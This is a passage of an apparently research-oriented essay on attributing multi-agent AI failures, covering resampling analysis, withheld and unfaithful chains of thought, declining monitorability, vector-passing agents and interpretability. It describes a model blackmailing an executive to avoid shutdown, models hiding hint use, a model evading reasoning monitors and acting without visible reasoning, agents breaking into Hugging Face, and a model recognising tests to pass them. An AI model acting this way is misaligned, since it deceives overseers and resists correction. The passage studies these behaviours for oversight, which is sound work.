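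Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The money leaves when the agent calls the tool, but by then it has already decided. Rerunning the agent from the call onwards therefore still issues the refund, whereas rerunning it from the decision can prevent it.

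Rerunning from one step also reruns every later step, which complicates the results. Suppose someone reruns the Madrid booking from the planner. The planner gives the same instruction as before, but the searcher and the checker both choose again, so late arrivals fall from 100% to 10%. Rerunning from the searcher also gives 10%. By this measure the planner looks just as important as the searcher, even though its instruction didn't change.

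Shah handles this with a *point-of-commitment rule*, which defines the cause as the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. Rerunning the Madrid booking from the checker gives a 50% chance of failure. Rerunning it from the payer gives 100%, because the payer always buys what the checker has approved. Under this rule, the checker is therefore the cause.

Shah's tool also estimates Shapley values, which assign the searcher twice as much blame as the checker. The travel manager could cite the rule to support blaming the checker, and the engineer could cite the Shapley values to support blaming the searcher. They would now agree on all the probabilities but still disagree about the cause, because the rule identifies the last chance to prevent the failure, while the Shapley values divide responsibility for it.

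The rule's answer can also depend on the number of reruns, which is another weakness. Suppose the payer has a 1% chance of questioning the landing time and refusing to buy the ticket. In 100 reruns it would do so about once, which is hard to tell from noise. In 10,000 it would do so about 100 times, and the rule would then pick the payer, although no sensible manager would blame it. A user could avoid this by ignoring effects below some minimum size, but someone would have to choose that size.

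To check the method, Shah built small artificial runs with known causes. In one, only the middle of three steps mattered, and the tool found it. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The tool gave those steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about zero. The total was 0.909, and the exact answer was 0.91. That answer fits two steps that each go wrong 30% of the time, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and an even split would give each step 0.455. The tool's arithmetic is evidently sound, but these runs were simple probability models, and a real failure with long conversations and live tools could be much harder to analyse.

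Shah acknowledges several limits. The tool doesn't handle real tools with side effects, and the demonstrations use simulated ones, because rerunning an agent that issued a refund could issue more real refunds. If a language model judges whether each rerun ended badly, its mistakes add noise. Computing Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of held steps. That number doubles with each added step, from 1,024 for ten steps to over a billion for 30, so the tool tests a random selection and reports the uncertainty. A rented model may not repeat its actions, so the tool also reports how often the replayed actions match the original ones.

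### Resampling a chain of thought

Researchers have applied the same idea within a single agent's reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, wanted to know which sentences in a chain of thought affect the final answer. They chose ten difficult maths problems that a small reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. At each sentence, they went back to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the reruns in which the model wrote something with a different meaning and compared the final answers with those it gave when the original sentence stayed in place. They measured the difference as

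D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a)),

where P(a) is the share of reruns that end in answer a when the sentence is different, and Q(a) is the share when it stays. If the sentence makes no difference, D is zero.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes up to four binary digits, and the model began working towards 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of reruns that reached 19 steadily fell. Sentence 13 was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share then rose sharply. If the researchers had stopped the model there and made it answer, as some earlier studies did, they would have missed the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

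Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Once the model had chosen a plan, it would usually do much the same calculations anyway. Many readers would probably look for the decisive step among the calculations, which made up a third of the sentences.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, examines a case where the apparent motive matters more. A model playing a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In some runs, it threatens to expose the affair. The researchers took 20 such runs from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

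The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences hardly affected what the models did, although anyone reading the transcript would naturally take them as the motive. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing sentences and resampling. Because a model may express the same idea again a few lines later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and counted the attempts. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind of sentence, and their absence gave a D of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

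Macar and colleagues don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no role, since a motive could influence a model without appearing in its text. But their thousands of reruns showed that a reader of one transcript would have given these sentences far too much weight.

They also found that the result depends on how an investigator changes a step. Handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail usually had little effect when inserted into the reasoning, and the models often ignored them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point worked much better, and for some targets they stopped the blackmail completely. The same problem could affect failure attribution, where researchers may correct a suspected mistake by writing in the right action themselves. If the run still fails, the step may still have been decisive, because the agent may have ignored a correction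 that it would never have written.

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computing it needs. Solutions in the maths study averaged 144 sentences, so running one model 100 times from each sentence of an average solution takes as many as 14,400 reruns. In a group, changing one agent's message can change what every other agent does next, so each rerun has to include all the agents that might react, their tools and a realistic copy of their environment.

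## Reasoning that is withheld, incomplete or never written

The researchers who resampled chains of thought had the full text. A firm that rents its models usually doesn't, because the large developers withhold it. Even the full text may omit what influenced the answer, and some of a model's reasoning is never written as text.

### What a customer receives

A reasoning model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI charges customers for these tokens but returns only a count of them and, if the customer asks, a summary. In a sample response in *Reasoning models*, an older version of OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were reasoning, so the customer would have seen about 14% of what it wrote.

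If the customer has asked OpenAI not to store the conversation, the response also includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The customer can't read the copy but can send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from that reasoning.

Anthropic has a similar policy. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Each block of reasoning comes with a "signature", which holds an encrypted copy of the full text. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 also return a summary by default, while newer ones leave the text field empty unless the customer requests a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic says that it withholds the full text to prevent misuse, and that some of its newest models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full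 reasoning, and the switch to summaries came with the Claude 4 models.

Google returns what Google's *Gemini thinking* calls thought steps, each with an encrypted signature and an optional summary that may be empty.

| Company | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not returned | On request | Included if OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic | Not returned | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | Always included |
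| Google | No field for it | Optional, and sometimes empty | Always included |

Reasoning can be missing from a user's logs even if they haven't changed any settings. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in the logs that Anthropic's coding tool keeps on his computer. He found a 600-character signature but no text.

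Open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models, are the exception, because whoever runs one can save everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the gpt-oss models' raw reasoning to users, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now.

### A log from three companies' models

Suppose the travel firm runs its planner on an OpenAI model, its searcher on Claude and its payer on Gemini, all with default settings. The log of the Lisbon booking would contain the messages, the tool calls and the fare page. It would show a token count for the planner's reasoning, an empty field and a long string of characters for the searcher's, and a similar string, perhaps with a summary, for the payer's.

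None of these agents could read the others' reasoning either. The payer knew about the searcher's choice only from the searcher's message, which the firm has. The log therefore contains everything that passed between the agents, but it doesn't fully show why each agent wrote what it did.

But some models can decrypt the reasoning of other models from the same company. On Anthropic's own service, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but not the other way round. OpenAI models in the same family, such as the three GPT-5.6 models, can reuse one another's reasoning. If the firm starts a booking with Opus 5.5 and finishes it with Fable 5.1, Fable 5.1 can use reasoning from Opus 5.5 that appears in the firm's log only in encrypted form.

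The encryption also makes experiments harder. On the newest Claude models, Anthropic checks whether anything before a reasoning block has changed. An investigator who restores the missing fare conditions in the recorded history and sends the rest back unaltered may get an error. She can leave out the reasoning from earlier turns, but then she is testing an agent without access to that reasoning. Reasoning blocks from four of these models also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, so an outside auditor could not continue the run from a copy of the log.

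Withheld reasoning is the easiest gap in these records to close, because the text exists or once did. OpenAI gave the withheld reasoning to the Hugging Face investigators. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that their work would have suffered badly without it. A firm that expects to need an investigation should probably keep the encrypted copies. If the provider does not store the conversation, the customer may hold the only copy, which the provider could in principle decrypt.

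### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a chain of thought mentions what changed the model's answer. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

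The team then took the cases where the model had switched to the hinted option and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. For the hints about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the team corrected for chance. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. That is about five random switches for each remaining option, so about five of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably random too, and the hint caused the other 25. If the model mentions the hint six times, its score is 6/25, or 24%, instead of 6/30, or 20%.

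Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an average of 2,064 tokens when it left the hint out and 1,439 when it mentioned it, so the models were not omitting hints to save space. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing a hinted but wrong answer. The model learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

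Someone with only one of these transcripts would see a long and plausible argument for option A. The researchers knew the hint mattered because they had also asked the question without it. An investigator has to decide how much to infer when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that some remark in the agent's input swayed it, and she finds no mention of the remark in its reasoning. If its reasoning mentions such remarks 90% of the time when they sway it, her estimate should fall to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2%. If the rate is 25%, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, her estimate should fall only to 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%.

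### When a model has to write its steps down

The hints in these experiments were easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can choose A without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. On a harder task, it may have more need to write out its reasoning.

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 61 in DeepSeek-V3. Each layer can use the activations of earlier tokens, but only those computed by the layers below it. A calculation that needs more than 61 sequential steps therefore has to go through a written token, because only a new token takes the result back to the first layer. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 has about 61,000 sequential steps before it answers.

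Two studies from 2025 support this argument. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR repeated the hint experiments with clues that took some effort to use. When a clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing out its steps, the reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that reasoning a model needs in order to find an answer is much harder to leave out than reasoning it writes to justify one.

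These results are compatible with Anthropic's, and together they suggest which parts of a transcript deserve trust. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to combine credentials, server addresses and earlier failures over many hours. They could hardly have done that without writing it down, so the transcripts are probably good evidence of *how* the attack worked. Deciding to join the attack may have taken too little computation to require written reasoning, so the agents' stated motives are weaker evidence of why they joined. The resampled blackmail runs also pointed to this weakness in stated motives.

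However, the argument shows only that some trace of a long calculation must pass through the text, not that a person will recognise it. The investigators at OpenAI often needed other parts of a transcript to understand a single phrase.

### Less informative reasoning in 2026

OpenAI measures monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell from a model's record what the model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. In December 2025 its researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that further training by trial and error had not reduced monitorability much on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, including difficult science questions with hints, the chains got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

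OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. The decline held across most output lengths, so shorter answers cannot fully explain it.

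OpenAI also tested whether its models could change the way they write their reasoning when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the results from more than 13,000 tasks. For chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, these were the shares of cases in which each model followed the instruction:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
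| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

This measures ability, and a model that can edit its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. But the older models' low scores gave readers a reason to trust the text without assuming the models would behave well, and that reason is now much weaker. In one test, Astra wrote less reasoning when OpenAI merely told it that someone was monitoring it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens. A complete transcript of such a run can therefore contain nothing about why the agent acted.

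OpenAI gives several reasons not to overreact to its findings about evasion. The findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The first point is fair but incomplete. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card to show that OpenAI's standard tests also found a decrease, and that instructions to evade monitoring lowered the results further. The comparison of flags is hard to interpret. If the monitors that raised them relied on the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean better behaviour, less revealing text, or both. OpenAI revised the card six days later to say that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures alongside the limits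 of its monitoring.

The trend seems to have continued since. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Zvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they also have access to the model's actions.

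OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measures how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that predict text better or have certain changes to their architecture did better at unwritten reasoning. Trial-and-error training and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If that is right, the evidence that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning will apply to fewer tasks each year, because models will be able to do more of them while producing a single token.

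### Reasoning in activations

Every model does some reasoning between one token and the next. If the searcher has to choose between a €130 fare with a €15 bag fee and a €140 fare with no fee, a capable model can name the second airline immediately, without writing out the €145 total for the first. The addition and comparison, or whatever the model does instead, happen in its activations, so the transcript shows only the fares, the fee and the choice.

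Researchers have trained models to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Normally, only the token that the software picks goes back to the first layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut, which skips the choice and feeds the last layer's activations straight back in as the next input. The researchers started with examples that contained written reasoning, then replaced the first step with vectors (lists of numbers), then the first two steps, and so on.

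The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to test Coconut, a method that has a model reason in vectors instead of words. With Coconut, GPT-2 solved 97.0% of logic puzzles that require searching through a network of statements, compared with 77.5% when it was trained to reason in writing. On school maths problems, Coconut did worse, with 34.1% against 42.9%. The researchers suggest that a vector helps with the puzzles because it can keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. If so, translating each vector into its nearest word could mislead a reader about the model's reasoning.

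Another approach, called recurrent depth, keeps the written tokens but does more computation before each one. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model that runs the same block of layers as many times as the operator chooses. If a 61-layer model ran all its layers ten times per token, it could do 610 steps in sequence before writing each token, so a long calculation would leave fewer traces in the text.

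It is unclear whether any leading commercial model works like this. Shortly before Astra's launch, The Information reported that OpenAI had partly developed it with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides some of its reasoning. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* names the technique as recurrent depth and treats its use as established. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report "confused" but gave no details. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, which is consistent with the report but far from enough to confirm it.

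Pachocki co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. At the launch he said that OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitorability beyond a certain level, which he did not specify, and promised, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence."

### Agents that exchange vectors

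If a model can feed activations back to itself, it can also pass them to another model. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* by Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) describes an experimental system, LatentMAS, whose agents cooperate without writing to one another. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn. It works like this:

1. The planner's model reads the question and its instructions as ordinary text.
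2. Instead of choosing a token, the software takes the last layer's activations, h, and computes e = hW. The grid of numbers W converts them into the form that the first layer expects. The researchers calculate W from the model's existing weights, so the model needs no extra training.
3. The model processes e as if it were the next token, and the software repeats this for a set number of steps.
4. At every step, each layer stores some numbers for later steps to draw on. The software gives the planner's whole store to the critic, whose model treats it as something that it has already read.
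5. The critic and the refiner add their own instructions and vectors in the same way. Only the solver writes text, which is the answer.

Zou and colleagues tested the system on nine benchmarks with open-weight Qwen3 models. It produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens than agents that exchanged text, and ran about four times as fast. They report accuracy gains of up to 14.6%. The savings in tokens and time give developers a commercial reason to build such systems, even if they don't want to hide anything.

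A message log of one run would contain the question, the four agents' instructions and the answer. Where the planner's plan and the critic's objections would normally be, it would have nothing. The operator could save the vectors, but they take up a lot of space. For the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, each step adds

40 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes = 163,840 bytes

to the store. If three agents take 40 steps each, that comes to nearly 20 megabytes, in place of messages that might have filled a page or two.

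Saving the vectors may not be necessary. The software makes no random draws until the solver starts to write, so anyone with the same weights and text can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. The record could therefore be complete enough for a full replay and still not show a reader what information the planner passed to the critic. An investigator could blank out the planner's store to see whether the answer changes, but would need tools for reading activations to learn what the store contained.

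Najarro and colleagues based their case for legible groups on agents that talk in natural language. LatentMAS shows that this depends on how the group is built, since its agents exchange vectors instead. If the travel firm's agents worked this way, the log would still include the search for flights, the fare page and the purchase, because an airline's website can't read vectors. It would not include any request from the planner for a refundable fare, so the accountant could not tell whether the planner had failed to ask for one or the searcher had ignored the request.

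There is no public evidence that a commercial multi-agent product passes vectors between its agents. The agents in the July attack wrote to one another in text, though some of it was strange. A firm that rents its models could not build LatentMAS on them, because the method needs access to the numbers inside the model. Agents built on different models would also need a translator. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a small network that converts one model's stored numbers into a form another can use, but each pair of models needs its own training.

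A company that runs its own models faces none of these obstacles, and its customers might not notice the difference. Gemini, for example, returns encrypted items that Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes as representations of the model's "internal thought process". A customer with one of these items in a log cannot tell whether it contains words.

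## What reading a model's weights has revealed

An operator who saved every vector that LatentMAS's agents exchanged would still have to work out what information the planner had passed to the critic. The same problem arises whenever a model makes a decision without writing out its reasoning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use the numbers inside a model to work out what it is computing. They have explained some small pieces of model behaviour in detail, but they disagree about how much further they can get.

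### Why the numbers don't explain themselves

A single weight has no meaning apart from the weights around it. The first weight in the toy layer from *Neuron Interpretation* was 0.34. Doubling all three weights in its row doubles the row's output. Halving every weight in the next layer that multiplies this output cancels the change, so the new network matches the original on every input, although it has 0.68 where the original has 0.34.

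Neurons, the units that produce these outputs, are only a little easier to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated functions. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a model has to store three concepts in two activations:

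| Concept | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Glacier | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A −0.5 in the first position could mean a violin or a glacier. Both numbers together distinguish them, as long as the text is about only one thing. A text about a violin on a glacier would give −1 and 0, the negative of the values for a refund. This causes the model few problems because such texts are rare.

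Real models have far more concepts to fit in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may have a billion or more.

### Features and the links between them

To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network that imitates parts of the first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version in which the neurons' place is taken by up to 30 million units called features. Training the second network minimises

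reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty.

The reconstruction error measures how far the features' combined output is from the original neurons' output. The sparsity penalty grows when many features are active at once, and the researchers choose λ to balance the two. As a result, only around a hundred features are active at each token. A person can often guess what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

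The researchers then draw a graph for one prompt, with a link wherever one feature raised or lowered another's activity. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software drops the weak ones and people group features that play the same role.

Lindsey's team used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph of these steps describes an imitation of the model, so the team had to check it against the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento".

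Jonas and Kording had also switched off parts of their chip, but learned little about how it worked. Lindsey's team had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could test a specific prediction.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The best-known result from this work concerns a sum. A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper usually adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something else. It worked along separate paths at the same time:

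- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, and that is 95.

The feature for the pair of endings acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs such a step. A feature is active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold, which we can count as zero. Suppose that a single feature could detect directly that two digits add up to 5. Let u(a) be what the first digit contributes and v(b) what the second contributes. The feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

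u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0.

Adding the two and regrouping gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0.

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore has to detect particular pairs first and then combine them.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text. Someone with only the transcript would have no reason to suspect that the explanation was wrong, because it is sensible and the answer is correct.

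To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed some of its features in the model. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9, but barely changed its estimate of the sum's size. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the paths are separate. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same logic would predict 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

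The addition feature was also active in text that was not obviously arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature was active where the model had to predict that year. When Lindsey's team replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In Creel's terms, the team had recovered part of the algorithm the model had learned, and that part applied beyond the run they started from.

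### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from that quarter, and say that even those examples captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Part of the loss occurs because the imitation doesn't fully match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested an imitation of a small research model, leaving out the easiest cases, and it predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. When they study a particular prompt, they add the differences back in so that the outputs match, but nobody can interpret those differences.

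The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. The graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the model drew on that position. This would be a serious gap for the travel firm. If the searcher had read the whole fare page and still bought the wrong ticket, the accountant would want to know why it used the price and ignored the conditions.

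Each graph explains the choice of one token after one prompt. An agent may write thousands of tokens in a run, with a context thousands of times longer than "36+59". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use AI agents for some of the interpretation. One agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on new prompts, and its explanations are better than labels a model writes in a single attempt. This could save a lot of labour, though investigators would depend on AI readers, as they did at OpenAI.

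These graphs mostly come from activations on a particular prompt. Ameisen's team also tried to read the connections between features directly from the weights, without any prompt. Many of the strongest connections made no sense because they linked features that are never active together and so never affect each other. The connections made more sense once the team added statistics about which features occur together in real text. Even a complete set of weights is therefore easier to interpret with some knowledge of the text the model processes.

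### Finding a goal that someone hid

Detecting a bad motive in a model is very different from explaining how it does a sum. Marks and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this with an audit in which the right answer was known. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to give it a hidden goal. Other researchers, who had not been told the goal, then tried to discover it.

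Amodei describes what appears to be the same exercise. A red team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to identify it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools.

The audit shows that investigators can sometimes discover a model's unstated goal. It is unclear from Amodei's account how much the tools helped, since a team that used them might have succeeded just by questioning the model. The audit was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't have tried such an audit without the research model.

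### The words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a method whose output is less detailed than a graph but much quicker to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a model's activations at any layer into a short list of words. These are roughly the words that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

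The method starts by asking how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) the activations at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over many positions and 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ gives an estimate of their effect on the last layer. The model's own final step then converts this into a score for every token. The averaging matters because, in any one text, a change may affect the next word for reasons peculiar to that text.

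The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that the lens picks out. In one example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, while the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or a planted instruction in a web search result. A firm could use the lens to check whether its searcher had detected something odd on a fare page without reporting it.

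The J-space also seems to affect what the model does. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using it could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

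The results on misbehaving models are probably the most useful to an investigator. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the test had missed.

The J-lens has several limits:

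- It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise.
- Most of the model's features are outside the J-space, so a clean list doesn't mean that nothing else is going on.

A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Secretly" could appear because an agent plans to deceive someone, or because it has just read about another agent's plan to do so. The investigator would need the transcript to tell these apart, and might also need an experiment.

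Most of these results come from a company studying its own models, so outside checks are valuable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company also invited comments from outside experts, including two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the work. Neither the small example nor the commentary replicates the main experiments.

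### How much more researchers can expect to learn

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei said he wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, which would be likely to reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on researchers achieving this within five to ten years. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

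A month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that trying to explain models piece by piece was probably a mistake. They pointed out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind has to fit into about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

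In one study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well.

The argument from size is strong against a complete explanation but weaker against an answer to one question. The account of 36 + 59 fits in a paragraph because it covers only addition. Even so, it has an exception, the unexpected 91, of the kind that Hendrycks and Hiscott would predict. They still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend studying patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without following molecules. They also note that a real MRI scan can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. A good part of their disagreement with Amodei is therefore about method, although he is much more hopeful about detailed tracing.

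Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been among those trying to explain models in full. Its leader, Neel Nanda, describes the team's change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now starts from a practical safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures success by whether the method solves a test problem. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious hope is probably dead.

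The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found a misbehaviour rate of 0%, but the model often recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented "this is a test". When they subtracted it, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and more elaborate feature-based methods did no better. The paper also warns that it is hard to be sure such a change comes from removing the model's awareness of the test rather than from a side effect.

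Some readers thought the DeepMind team was giving up too much. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs around a practical goal, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another commenter replies that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements. The team accepts that the ambitious approach might still work with enough time, and calls it one bet among several.

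Results since then seem to support the team's view that partial tools are useful, though they do not rule out something better. The J-lens reads more of a model's unspoken activity than earlier methods could, but it gives a list of words, not the rule that produced them. The prospects of a full explanation are especially poor for agents. The DeepMind team lists random sampling, long conversations and tool calls among the reasons complete reverse-engineering remains far away, and agents involve all three. Researchers have begun to work on such cases. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), for example, is a case study of agents that hallucinate parts of web pages.

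### Thousands of agents with the same weights

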